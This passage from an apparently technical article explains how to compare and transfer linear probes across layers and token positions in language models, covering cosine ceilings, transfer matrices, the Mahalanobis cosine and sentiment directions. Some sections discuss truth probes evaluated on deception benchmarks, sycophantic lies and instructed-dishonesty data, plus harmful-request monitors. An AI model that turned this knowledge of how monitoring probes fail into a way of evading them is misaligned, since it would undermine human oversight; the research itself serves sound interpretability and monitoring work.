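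The ceiling may differ between sites, since truth can be weak at one and strong at another. If the errors are independent, the observed cosine is approximately

observed cosine = true cosine × √(r_A r_B),

where r_A and r_B are the ceilings at the two sites. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the equivalent formula for correlations between language models. For example, if the ceilings are 0.33 and 0.83, an observed cosine of 0.30 corresponds to a true cosine of about 0.57. That paper also gives a case where noise cannot explain a low value. It measured how much irrelevant context changed each model's performance on individual questions. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, these measurements had corrected reliabilities of at least 0.75 in all eight models, yet their correlations between models were near 0.

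The correction is unreliable when the sample is very small. If both ceilings are 0.2, it multiplies the observed cosine, and any random error in it, by five. The Spearman–Brown formula is also only approximate for trained probes, because it assumes that doubling the data halves the squared error, which may not hold for logistic regression with a penalty.

*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares the cosine between two directions in language models, one for false negatives and one for false positives, with each direction's split-half cosine, which serves as a ceiling. It keeps each patient's data in one half. A study of statements about cities should likewise keep all the statements about Paris in the same half, because they share accidental features.

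The clinical paper also subtracts one direction from the other and tests the difference on patients outside the training data. If both directions estimate the same thing, the difference is only noise, and its AUROC should be near 0.5.

### Errors shared between sites

All these calculations assume independent errors, but studies usually fit the directions at both sites to the same sentences. If the true statements happen to include more long country names than the false ones, this affects both estimates. The expected dot product then includes the shared error:

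E[d̂_A · d̂_B] = d_A · d_B + 2C/n,

where C measures how strongly the within-class variation at one site matches that at the other, coordinate by coordinate. It equals T if the activations are identical at both sites and 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose the real truth directions at two sites are perpendicular, with |d|² = 4 and T = 400 at each site, and C = 320. With 100 examples per class, the shared error adds 6.4 to the dot product. Dividing by the expected squared length of 12 gives a fitted cosine of 0.53, although the real cosine is 0. If the real directions are identical, the fitted cosine is (4 + 6.4)/12, or 0.87, which is above the supposed ceiling of 0.33. With 1,000 examples per class, the fitted cosine for perpendicular directions is still 0.13.

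Fitting the two directions to different sentences avoids shared sampling errors. One can fit the direction at site A to half of the sentences and the direction at site B to the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. The correction should then use the ceilings for half the sample, which are 0.20 instead of 0.33 at 100 examples per class. Henry's split-half check averaged 0.970, which rules out large sampling errors at the layers he tested, so shared errors should matter little there. They matter more at early layers and at tokens where truth has a weak effect.

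### Why the sign matters

The sign of a cosine between two mean-difference directions is meaningful as long as both sites use the same labels. Swapping the labels reverses both directions, and (−u) · (−v) = u · v, so the cosine stays the same. Henry uses absolute cosines on the grounds that the sign of a mean difference only reflects which class we label positive. That is true of a single direction, but taking absolute values hides reversals between sites.

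Marks and Tegmark found a reversal in LLaMA-2-13B when they compared affirmative city statements with negated ones. In early layers, the two sets separated true from false in opposite directions, possibly because the directions tracked close association rather than truth. The axes of separation were then roughly perpendicular for some layers and later aligned. If the cosines went from −1 through 0 to 1, their absolute values would go from 1 through 0 and back to 1, so the early reversal would look the same as the later agreement.

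Similarly, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on true and false statements that came after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. True statements counted as lies in this dataset because they went against the instruction. On ordinary truth datasets, the probe had an AUROC of about 0.28. Reversing its scores would give about 0.72, so the probe picked up something related to truth, but with the opposite sign.

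Some methods leave a direction's sign undetermined. For example, contrast-consistent search looks for a direction that puts statements with opposite truth values far apart, without using labels for which one is true, so the result could point from false to true or from true to false. One can fix the sign at each site with a few labelled statements before computing the cosine.

Absolute values can suit other questions. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses them for its activation patterns because it measures how strongly each brain region is involved, and the sign can depend on choices such as the class labels. Averages of absolute cosines need a baseline above 0, because random directions in d dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.8/√d, or 0.08 in 100 dimensions.

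### The causal inner product

The ordinary dot product weights every coordinate equally, which isn't obviously correct. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that training does not determine which inner product is right for a model's output vectors.

A language model gives the next token y after a text x a probability proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), where λ(x) is the model's final vector for the text and γ(y) is a fixed vector for the token, called its unembedding. Multiplying every token vector by an invertible matrix A and every text vector by the inverse of A's transpose leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

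The angles between concept directions can change even when the model's predictions don't. Suppose two concepts have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) among the token vectors, so their cosine is 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every token vector by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every text vector by 3, the predictions stay the same, but the concept directions become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8.

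Park and colleagues choose between such descriptions by starting from concepts that can vary independently, which they call causally separable. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French and male or female. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because the same word can't undergo both changes at once. A causal inner product is any inner product that makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular.

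They also assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing one concept reveals little about a separable one. This leads to the formula

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the token vectors over the whole vocabulary. If the token vectors in the example originally had a variance of 1 along each axis and no correlation, the stretching makes the variances 9 and 1. The inner product of (3, 1) and (3, −1) is then 9/9 − 1/1 = 0, as it was before the stretching. The formula is not the only possibility, though. The assumptions leave as many free parameters as there are dimensions, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing among them.

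They tested the new inner product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, with larger values among related concepts such as pairs of languages. The same matrix, Cov(γ)⁻¹, also turns a direction among token vectors into one that can steer the model. They multiplied the male-to-female direction by this matrix and added the result to the model's final vector for "Long live the". As they increased its strength, "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word. This has the same form as LDA, which multiplies the difference between class means by an inverse covariance, but the covariance here comes from the vocabulary rather than from labelled sentences.

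*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that whitening makes almost any concepts nearly perpendicular. Its follow-up to Park and colleagues' work applied the method to emotions and found that words for joy clustered around 0 along the sadness direction, where one would expect negative values. Categories of unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus" gave similar plots, and so did random, untrained token vectors. A reader replied that the way the axes were constructed may guarantee part of this pattern. Still, the results for random vectors show that a causal inner product near 0 is little evidence of what a model has learned. The larger values among related concepts are more informative.

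The case for the causal inner product is also weaker inside the network, where comparisons between sites take place. Stretching the residual stream changes the length that RMSNorm divides by, so one can't stretch it as freely as the final vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that versions of the hypothesis differ in which representations they treat as the same. The ordinary cosine is well defined if those representations can differ only by a rotation, but not if they can differ by any invertible matrix.

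Park and colleagues do not address intermediate layers, and their method only works for concepts that pairs of single words can express. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but no such pair captures the general difference between true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and false ones. It is also unclear why the covariance of the vocabulary should determine angles at layer 10. Ying and colleagues instead use the covariance of the test activations. Their measure, which they call the Mahalanobis cosine, relates the angle between two probes to how well one works on the other's data.

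## Testing a probe at another position or layer

Probe transfer means testing a probe at a token position or layer other than the one where it was trained. It shows directly whether the probe still works there, which the cosine similarity between two probes' weights does not. Testing each probe at every other probe's training site gives a matrix of results, whose pattern can show whether a direction persists through many layers, works at only one, or reappears at a later token.

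### Filling the matrix

The sentence "The city of Paris is in France." has 64 sites that could carry its truth value, "France" and the full stop at 32 layers each. The procedure for comparing them is:

1. Run every labelled sentence through the model and store its activations at all 64 sites.
2. Divide the sentences into a training set and a test set, keeping all 64 activations of a sentence in the same set.
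3. Fit one probe at each site, using only the training sentences.
4. Score the test sentences at every site with every probe, without refitting.
5. Enter the AUROCs in a matrix with a row for each training site and a column for each test site.

The matrix has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells. The 64 diagonal cells are ordinary probe results, where each probe is tested at the site it was trained on. The other cells need little extra compute, because scoring a stored activation takes only a dot product.

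The second step is easy to get wrong. A thousand sentences give 64,000 activations, and splitting them at random could put the Paris sentence's layer 15 activation in the training set and its layer 16 activation in the test set. These differ only by what one layer added. A probe that had memorised the sentence would then classify it correctly at both layers, and neighbouring layers would seem to share a direction even if the labels were random.

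Related sentences should also be kept in the same split. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models and applied them unchanged to newer models trained from those bases. The prompts came in matched harmful and harmless types, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos held out each type together with its counterpart and chose the layer using only the remaining prompts. The best entry in a transfer matrix should likewise be chosen without using the test prompts, since the highest of 4,096 AUROCs will be partly luck.

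The matrix comes from neuroscience. *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014) described it as the temporal generalization method, with rows and columns that are moments in a brain recording instead of sites in a network. In one experiment, people heard four identical sounds and then a fifth that was either the same or different. Classifiers could distinguish the two cases between about 100 and 400 milliseconds after the fifth sound, but each classifier worked only near the time point it was trained on. The brain's response to the odd sound was therefore a series of different patterns, which a plot of accuracy over time would not have shown.

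### Two sites with the same class difference

An off-diagonal value can be low even when the class difference is the same at both sites, as in the two-site example from the previous section. In that example, the class difference was (1, 0) and each coordinate had a within-class variance of 1 at both sites, but the correlation between the coordinates was 0.9 at site A and −0.9 at site B.

A useful measure here is d-prime, the distance between the two classes' mean scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class:

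d-prime = w · d / √(wᵀ Σ w),

where w is the probe's weights, and d and Σ are the class difference and within-class covariance at the test site. If the scores in both classes are Gaussian with the same spread σ, the difference between a random true statement's score and a random false one's has a mean of d-prime × σ and a standard deviation of σ√2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

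AUROC = Φ(d-prime / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

Probe A has weights (1, −0.9). At its own site, the class means of its scores differ by 1 and the within-class variance is 0.19, which gives a d-prime of 1/√0.19 = 2.29 and an AUROC of about 0.95. At site B, the means still differ by 1, but the variance is 3.43, so d-prime falls to 0.54 and the AUROC to about 0.65.

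| AUROC | Tested at A | Tested at B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Probe B | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Mean-difference probe from either site | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Probe A fails at site B because its second weight, which removed noise at site A, adds noise at site B. The mean-difference probe is worse than probe A at site A but better at site B, and it transfers without loss.

*The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans*, a study of brain recordings, notes that a classifier's failure to generalize from one time to another shows a change in the format of the representation only if the noise is stable. One way to check this in a transformer is to compute two transfer matrices, one for trained probes and one for mean-difference probes. If transfer fails only for the trained probes, a change in the noise is a likely cause.

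### Diagonals, blocks and asymmetry

If the matrix has high AUROCs on its diagonal and low ones around it, each site carries the information, but probes from other sites cannot use it. King and Dehaene's simulations produce this pattern with a chain of separate brain regions, each briefly active. In a transformer, it could come from layers that keep replacing the truth direction, or from noise that keeps changing.

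A bright block means that the same weights work across a range of sites. Gilg and colleagues found one in Gemma-3-27B when they measured the correlation between a probe's predictions and the model's preferences on held-out tasks. A probe trained at any layer from about 26 onwards predicted preferences nearly as well at the other layers in that range as at its own. Probes transferred poorly between early and late layers in both directions. The early layers did carry some of the information, since a probe trained and tested at layer 2 reached a correlation of about 0.6.

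Some of this block may reflect what the residual stream carries from layer to layer. A comparison with unrelated labels would show how much of the block is specific to preferences. Tsatsos made this kind of comparison for rotations between models, using 38 control directions fitted to labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How". The direction for harmful requests rotated about as much as most of the controls, so its rotation was little evidence of anything specific to harmfulness.

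Bright cells can also appear away from the diagonal, separated from it by dark cells. King and Dehaene's simulations produce them when a pattern disappears and later returns. With the sites ordered by token and then by layer, a probe trained on "France" at layer 12 might work at the full stop from layer 18 onwards but not before. We would expect this if an attention head copied the truth signal to the full stop without changing its direction.

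The matrix can also be asymmetric. Suppose the class difference is (3, 0) at "France" and (3, 4) at the full stop, and each coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The probe from "France" uses only the first coordinate and has a d-prime of 3 at both positions. The probe from the full stop has a d-prime of 5 at the full stop and 1.8 at "France". The AUROC is therefore 0.98 when the "France" probe is tested at the full stop, and 0.90 when the full stop probe is tested at "France".

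This asymmetry arises only because the signal is stronger at the full stop. At the other site, each probe reaches 60% of the d-prime of the probe trained there (3/5 and 1.8/3), which matches the cosine of 0.6 between the two class differences. A weak training signal can produce the opposite asymmetry by making the fitted weights less accurate. In King and Dehaene's simulations of a slowly growing signal, classifiers trained on the clearer data transfer better to the noisier data than the other way round.

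Differences in noise can make even the shares unequal. The second coordinate might vary much more at "France", because there it also depends on which country the sentence names. If its standard deviation there is 5 instead of 1, the probe from the full stop has a d-prime of only 0.45 at "France", which is 15% of that site's best, and an AUROC of 0.62. The probe from "France" still keeps 60% of the best d-prime at the full stop, so averaging the two shares into a single "transfer score" would hide the difference between them.

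*Evidence for a deep, distributed and dynamic code for animacy* reports an asymmetric matrix in an artificial deep network. Classifiers trained on early states worked only at neighbouring time steps, while those trained on later states worked over a wider window but failed on the early states. This suggests that the code changes quickly at first and then settles, though the later classifiers could also have worked over a wider window because their training signal was cleaner.

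### A shifted threshold

A probe can fail at a new site even though its direction still separates the classes. Suppose a probe classifies a statement as true if its score is above 0. At the training site, true statements average +1 and false ones −1, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the probe's accuracy is about 95%. At the test site, a shift in the activations along the probe's direction adds 5 to every score, so true statements average +6 and false ones +4. The probe now classifies all of them as true. Its accuracy falls to 50% on a balanced test set, but its AUROC is still 0.99 because the order of the scores has not changed.

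King and Dehaene prefer the AUROC to accuracy for this reason. In an example from Tsatsos, the probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts from a second benchmark in the four base models, and 38–68% in reasoning models trained from them. The AUROCs on this benchmark changed by no more than 0.042 in either direction, so the probes still ranked the prompts about as well, but their thresholds were in the wrong place.

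Re-centring fixes this kind of failure and requires no truth labels. The probe's score at its training site is w · (h − μ_A), where μ_A is the average activation at site A. To use the probe at site B, we keep w and replace μ_A with μ_B, the average activation there. In the example, this subtracts 5 from every score and restores accuracy to 95%.

However, re-centring requires a similar balance of classes. If 90% of the statements used to compute μ_B are true, their average score is 0.8 above the midpoint between the classes. Re-centring then moves the average for true statements from +1 to +0.2, and the probe classifies about 37% of them as false.

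Re-centring cannot change the AUROC at a single site, because it subtracts the same number from every score. It can change the AUROC of a monitor that pools scores from several positions. Suppose every true statement scores +1 at "France" and +6 at the full stop, while every false one scores −1 and +4. A false statement at the full stop then outranks a true one at "France". With equal numbers of statements at each position, the pooled AUROC is 0.75, although the probe separates true from false perfectly at each position.

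Some researchers also divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting a probe. Using the test site's standard deviations instead of the training site's is a larger change than re-centring, because it changes the probe's direction. A probe with weights (1, 1) on the scaled coordinates has weights (1, 1) on the raw activations if both standard deviations are 1, but (1, 0.1) if the second is 10. A matrix of test results is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which site's values it used.

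### Reversed rankings

The simplest cause of an AUROC near 0 at another site is a reversed class difference, such as (3, 0) at one layer and (−3, 0) at a later one. King and Dehaene describe a classifier that could tell where on a screen an image had appeared. Its predictions were worse than chance when the image disappeared, which suggests that the same pattern of brain activity returned with the opposite sign. They list the cause of such reversals as an open question.

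A reversed ranking does not always mean that the class difference has reversed, because a trained probe's weights also cancel noise. Probe A has weights of (1, −0.9), and the class difference at its training site is (1, 0). If the class difference at another site is (0.5, 1), true statements there score 0.4 lower than false ones on average, since 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. But the two class differences have a positive cosine of 0.45. One should check the sign of the mean-difference cosine before calling such a result a reversal of the truth direction.

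Averaging neighbouring cells can hide a reversal, since AUROCs of 0.1 and 0.9 average to 0.5. A researcher who saw only the average would conclude that the probe performed at chance at both sites.

### Fitting a map between sites

If a probe fails at another site, the information it detects may still be there in different coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) gives an extreme example, moving probes for trivia questions between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which were trained separately but both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. Applied directly, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.48, about the same as guessing. When the probes instead used each activation's relation to 300 reference points, called anchors, the average rose to 0.94.

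Within one model, the corresponding test is to fit a matrix M that predicts the activations at site A from those at site B for the same sentences. Probe A then scores M h_B instead of h_B. As with maps between models, the fit should use text without truth labels.

If we choose M by least squares, w_A · (M h_B) is exactly the least-squares prediction of probe A's score from the activation at site B, so a successful test shows that a linear formula can recover the score from that activation. It does not show that the model itself applies such a map, or that later layers treat the two directions alike. If probe A tracks the association between Paris and France instead of truth, the mapped probe will track that association just as well.

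The map can also overfit. A map between two sites with 4,096 coordinates each has nearly 17 million entries. If we fit it to 1,000 sentences, it can reproduce all their activations at site A exactly, even if we pair the sentences at random. We should therefore check that it also works on new sentences. Restricting M to rotations makes the claim stronger, because a rotation preserves all the angles between directions.

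A probe's failure at another site doesn't prove much either, because the relation between the sites may be nonlinear or the text used for fitting may contain too few factual statements. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* reports a partial failure between two small models from the 2023 Pythia family.

Probes moved from the 70-million-parameter model to the 160-million-parameter one without retraining worked reasonably well on most of the eight datasets, but not on those about code and language. Retraining the probes on the same transferred features restored their performance, so the features were still usable and only the probes' weights on them needed to change.

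### The Mahalanobis cosine

In the two-site example, the ordinary cosine between probes A and B is 0.10, but probe A keeps 24% of the available d-prime at site B (0.54/2.29). Tsatsos also found that probes kept a larger share of d-prime than the cosine would predict. In the four reasoning models, the direction for harmful requests had turned by 30–35 degrees, giving cosines of 0.82–0.86. If the two classes were round Gaussian clouds, the old probes should have kept 82–86% of the available d-prime, but they kept 88–98%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the uncertainty is large and the gap did not appear consistently in the chat models. The gap may exist because part of the rotation was into directions along which the prompts hardly vary.

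The Mahalanobis cosine takes such variation into account. For two probes with weights u and v, it is

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀ Σ v / (√(uᵀ Σ u) √(vᵀ Σ v)),

where Σ is a covariance matrix of the activations at the test site. If Σ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary cosine.

When Σ is the within-class covariance and v is the best linear probe at the test site, the measure equals the share of d-prime that the transferred probe u keeps. The best probe is the LDA probe, v = Σ⁻¹d, so Σv = d. This simplifies two parts of the formula:

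- The numerator uᵀ Σ v becomes u · d, the distance between the class means of the transferred probe's scores. Dividing it by √(uᵀ Σ u) gives the transferred d-prime.
- The remaining factor, √(vᵀ Σ v), is the native d-prime. This is because vᵀ Σ v = v · d, and the native d-prime is (v · d)/√(vᵀ Σ v).

Therefore,

cos_Σ(u, v) = transferred d-prime / native d-prime.

For u = (1, −0.9) and v = (1, 0.9) at site B, the numerator is 0.19 and the denominator is √3.43 × √0.19 = 0.81. The result is 0.24, the same as 0.54/2.29.

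One can also use the full covariance, which includes the difference between the classes. uᵀ Σ v is then the covariance of the two probes' scores over all the test statements, so the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between those scores. In the example, with equal numbers of true and false statements, this correlation is 0.35. It is higher than 0.24 because both probes give true statements higher scores than false ones.

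The covariance has to come from the test site. In the earlier example with noisy activations at "France", the within-class Mahalanobis cosine between the two probes is 0.6 with the covariance from the full stop and 0.15 with the covariance from "France". These are the shares that the probes keep when transferred to the full stop and to "France", respectively. An ordinary cosine has one value for each pair of probes, so it cannot represent this asymmetry.

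To test transfer, both probes must also score the same activations. Correlating probe A's scores at site A with probe B's scores at site B across the same sentences measures how well the scores agree, but not whether either probe transfers. The correlation can be near 1 even if the probes' weights are perpendicular and neither probe works at the other's site.

### Transfer between kinds of truth

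Ying and colleagues introduced this use of the Mahalanobis cosine in February 2026 to explain why a truth probe works on some kinds of statement and not on others. They built datasets for five kinds of truth:

- definitional, such as the number of sides of a triangle
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as what follows from two premises
- fictional, such as what a character did in a novel
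- ethical, meaning whether an action is wrong

The first four sets have about 1,200 statements each, half of them true. A language model generated these statements, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous ones by hand. The ethical set has 4,000 examples from an existing benchmark. The researchers also made a dataset of sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In addition, they used three earlier deception benchmarks and the instructed-dishonesty dataset described in the previous section.

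Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They averaged the activations at layer 33 over the tokens of the model's response and trained a logistic regression probe for each domain. The probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on their own domains and mostly transferred well among the five kinds of truth. For example, the definitional probe reached 0.99 on empirical statements, but the sycophancy probe reached only 0.60 on definitional ones. (A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them.)

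The ordinary cosine was near 0 for most pairs of domains, including pairs with excellent transfer. It explained 56% of the variance in AUROC (R² = 0.56), while the Mahalanobis cosine, computed with the full covariance of the test data, explained 98%. In simulations with five kinds of data, the Mahalanobis cosine's R² was always above 0.95, while the ordinary cosine's ranged from 0.01 to 0.55.

Ying and colleagues leave the reason for the nearly straight line to future work, but Gaussian scores would produce one. Suppose the test domain's own probe is the best linear one and has an AUROC of 0.99, and the classes are the same size. The full-covariance cosine then determines the transferred AUROC:

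| Mahalanobis cosine | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred AUROC | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

So an R² of 0.98 is less surprising than it sounds, because a probe whose scores correlate strongly with those of a nearly perfect probe on the same data must also rank that data well. The measure also can't replace a transfer test, because computing it requires a probe trained on the test domain, and anyone with the labels to train that probe can measure transfer directly. It is useful for showing that a low ordinary cosine may come from thousands of dimensions in which the activations barely vary.

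Ying and colleagues compared domains, using the same layer and the same averaging over tokens for every probe in the main comparison. When choosing the probe design, they also tried several layers and tested probes on the last token, the average over tokens, and every token separately. But they calculated the cosines between domains, not between token positions or layers. The derivation above also applies to sites, but the R² of 0.98 may not. Sites may differ more than domains do in how well their own probes work, and the same Mahalanobis cosine corresponds to a lower AUROC at a site with a weaker signal.

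### How much the wording gives away

If the words of a sentence give away its label, probes at many positions and layers can reach high AUROCs by detecting those words rather than truth. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing every probe's score with a floor, which is the score a classifier can reach using only simple features of the input.

Garg trained classifiers on short sequences of characters and words from the truth datasets of Marks and Tegmark, without using a language model's activations. The classifiers were near chance on most of the datasets, but their accuracy was 0.97–0.99 on the two datasets of number comparisons. If a truth probe does equally well on those two, that is little evidence that it detects more than the wording.

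The baseline text classifier was less accurate when the test statements came from a different dataset. After training on number comparisons, it had an accuracy of 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, while the published truth probes reached 0.97. After training on affirmative and negated city statements, the text classifier scored 0.50 on negated translations and the probes scored 0.96–0.99.

The usual matrix for transfer between sites uses the same dataset at every site. Moving a probe from layer 10 to layer 20 changes the activations but not the words, so a cue such as a particular number is equally available at both layers. With number comparisons, the wording could make all 4,096 cells bright. A stricter test changes both the site and the dataset, for example by training at "France" on city statements and testing at the full stop on translations.

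Garg also expresses a probe's score as a share of the headroom, the gap between the floor and the best possible score:

share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

With a floor of 0.49 and a ceiling of 1, the probe that scored 0.97 recovers 94% of the headroom. This share becomes unstable when the gap between floor and ceiling is small. If the floor is 0.98, an accuracy of 0.99 gives a share of 0.5, and 0.97 gives −0.5.

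The ceiling, meaning the best score a probe could reach, may be lower at some sites than at others. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, then tested them on data with more random error. A probe's R² for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best R² achievable from the data also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe captured a similar share of the headroom in both cases (78% and 82%), so the drop in its R² is not by itself evidence of a worse representation. In a transfer matrix, the AUROC of each site's own probe can serve as a rough ceiling for that site's column.

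The probes' advantage over text classifiers also depends on the test set. Tsatsos's probes had AUROCs of 0.88–0.93 on the matched prompts, compared with 0.73 for the best text classifier. On the second benchmark, their lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20.

A text classifier can also miss cues that a language model has learned. The spellings of "Paris" and "France" don't show that the two are closely associated, so a classifier trained on other cities would perform near chance on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." A probe could outperform the classifier at every site by detecting this association, without any information about whether the sentence is true.

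## Sentiment across words, punctuation and layers

A single word can express sentiment, whereas truth applies to a whole statement. A researcher can therefore fit a sentiment direction at a word such as "incredible" and test it at a later verb, at the comma that ends a clause, or at the same word several layers later. Tigges and colleagues ran all three kinds of test in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of open language models, and their study became a starting point for later work on sentiment and emotion directions.

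### Directions from 55 adjectives

The prompts were short film reviews built from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and the verb always had the same sentiment, so a negative review might pair "horrible" with "hated". The researchers used 55 adjectives for fitting and another 30 for testing, and kept all eight verbs for testing.

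At each layer, they fitted a direction to the activations at the adjectives in five ways. Two were the mean difference and logistic regression. The other three were:

- K-means, which sorts the activations into two clusters without using labels and takes the line between the cluster centres
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, also without labels
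- distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for the direction with the greatest effect on the model's output

DAS uses directional patching, which replaces only the component of an activation along a chosen direction with its value from another input. Suppose the direction is (1, 0), and the activation at the adjective is (2, 5) in a positive review and (−3, 1) in a negative one. Patching the negative review's component into the positive review gives (−3, 5). DAS adjusts the direction until these swaps change the predicted next word as much as possible, for example from "great" to "terrible".

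These are the cosines between the five directions in the first layer of GPT2-small:

| | K-means | PCA | Mean difference | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| K-means | | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| PCA | | | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Mean difference | | | | 0.99 |

A random direction had a cosine of at most 0.024 with any of the five directions, so Tigges and colleagues treat them all as noisy versions of the same direction. All five directions in the table come from the same activations at the same site, yet the DAS and K-means directions are 43 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.73). If a DAS direction from adjectives and a K-means direction from commas also had a cosine of 0.73, the choice of method alone could explain the gap.

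If we used the same method at both positions, we could expect a higher value, but not necessarily 0.99. The five methods share any sampling error because they all used the same 55 adjectives, whereas two directions found from different words would not. The near-perfect agreement between logistic regression and the mean difference may also come partly from a penalty on the weights, which pulls the two directions together.

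Similar directions can differ a lot in their effects. In Pythia-1.4b, directional patching with DAS reversed the predicted sentiment in every pair of template reviews, compared with 73–86% for the other methods. Tigges and colleagues then tried 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real one-sentence film reviews with human labels. DAS reversed 53.5% of these predictions, and the other four methods reversed only 12–17%. These figures are for the best layer in each case, and the table of cosines is for a different model.

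They also let DAS use more than one dimension. With three, it reversed only 39% of the predictions on the real reviews. The extra dimensions improved the fit to the template but didn't help on other text, which is some evidence that one dimension is enough to capture what the adjectives and real reviews have in common.

### The adjective direction at verbs and adverbs

Tigges and colleagues tested transfer between token positions by fitting two K-means clusters to the activations at the adjectives in each layer, then assigning the activation at each held-out verb to one of them. In GPT2-small, this method classified 83% of the verbs correctly at the embeddings, 100% after each of layers 1 to 11, and 58% after layer 12. The percentages for GPT2-small's verbs and adjectives are all multiples of one twelfth, so the test set may have had only 12 prompts.

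The perfect scores are weak evidence that adjectives and verbs share a sentiment direction, because each verb follows an adjective with the same sentiment. Attention could copy the sentiment of "incredible" to "enjoyed", and the clusters would then classify the verb correctly even if the verb's own sentiment had a different direction. Only the 83% score at the embeddings, before any attention layer, depends on the verb alone.

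A second test avoids this problem by using sentences about a traveller in which an adverb is the only emotional word. The adjective clusters did much worse on this test. Accuracy in GPT2-small was 50% at the embeddings, reached 84% after layer 6 and fell to 32% after layer 12. In GPT2-medium, it stayed near 50% in the first few layers and reached 95% after layer 11.

Several of the early accuracies are exactly 50%. Adjectives and adverbs may share a direction only in the middle layers, but a shifted threshold could also produce 50% accuracy by putting every adverb in the same class. An AUROC would distinguish the two explanations. The collapse after the last layer fits Oskin's finding that the final layers add components for the next word.

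### Summary positions

In the template, the model has to predict a word such as "great" several tokens after the adjective. Tigges and colleagues found that attention in GPT2-small copies sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the last token both directly and indirectly. In the indirect route, two attention heads in layer 7 copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the second "movie", and heads in layers 8 and 9 copy it from there to the last token. The second "movie" therefore acts as a summary position, a token at which the model gathers information about the preceding words, even though "movie" has no sentiment of its own.

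In this circuit's heads at the adjective and the verb, patching only along the sentiment direction reversed 58% of the predictions, while patching whole vectors reversed 97%. So the direction accounts for most of the effect, but the heads also respond to something outside it.

Punctuation can also be a summary position. Tigges and colleagues showed this in Pythia-2.8b with stories about two people. A story might begin "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", followed by the opposite about Mary. Both are then invited to a gala, and the story ends with "John feels very", where the right next word is "nervous". The researchers measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for the right word minus its score for the wrong one.

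They found that several important attention heads drew mainly on the comma after "John hates parties". To measure how much the comma mattered, they replaced the value vectors, which contain what a head copies from each position, with those from a story with the opposite preferences. They kept the attention weights fixed so that the model could not attend to other tokens instead.

| Values replaced | Change in logit difference |
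|---|---|
| Phrases before the commas, and the commas | −75% |
| Phrases only | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The commas thus mattered about as much as the words they follow. The separate effects also add up to the joint effect, as we might expect, because an attention head with fixed attention weights outputs a weighted sum of the values.

However, this experiment replaced whole value vectors, so it shows that the commas carry John's and Mary's preferences, but not that the commas and verbs represent them in the same direction, because attention can change a vector's direction as it copies it.

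The model relied more on summary positions when the relevant phrase was further away. In another version of the stories, Tigges and colleagues put irrelevant sentences about hats after each preference and compared the full stops with the phrases before them. Replacing the values at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing those at the phrases when there was no filler, 0.63 with 10 tokens of filler, 0.92 with 18, and 1.15 with 22. This ratio could rise because the full stops matter more or because the phrases matter less. Either way, a probe tested only on emotional words would miss a larger share of what the model uses as the filler gets longer.

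### Removing the direction from real reviews

The better evidence for a shared direction at commas comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Tigges and colleagues took reviews that contain a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classifies correctly, so the model's accuracy before ablation was 100%. They then used directional ablation, which removes only the component of an activation along a chosen direction. For example, ablating the direction (1, 0) turns (2, 5) into (0, 5). They found the directions by using DAS on the template reviews.

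| Removed | Change in accuracy | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction at every token | −38 points | −71% |
| Sentiment direction at commas | −18 points | −18% |
| All differences between commas | −19 points | −17% |
| Random directions at every token | less than 1 point | less than 1% |

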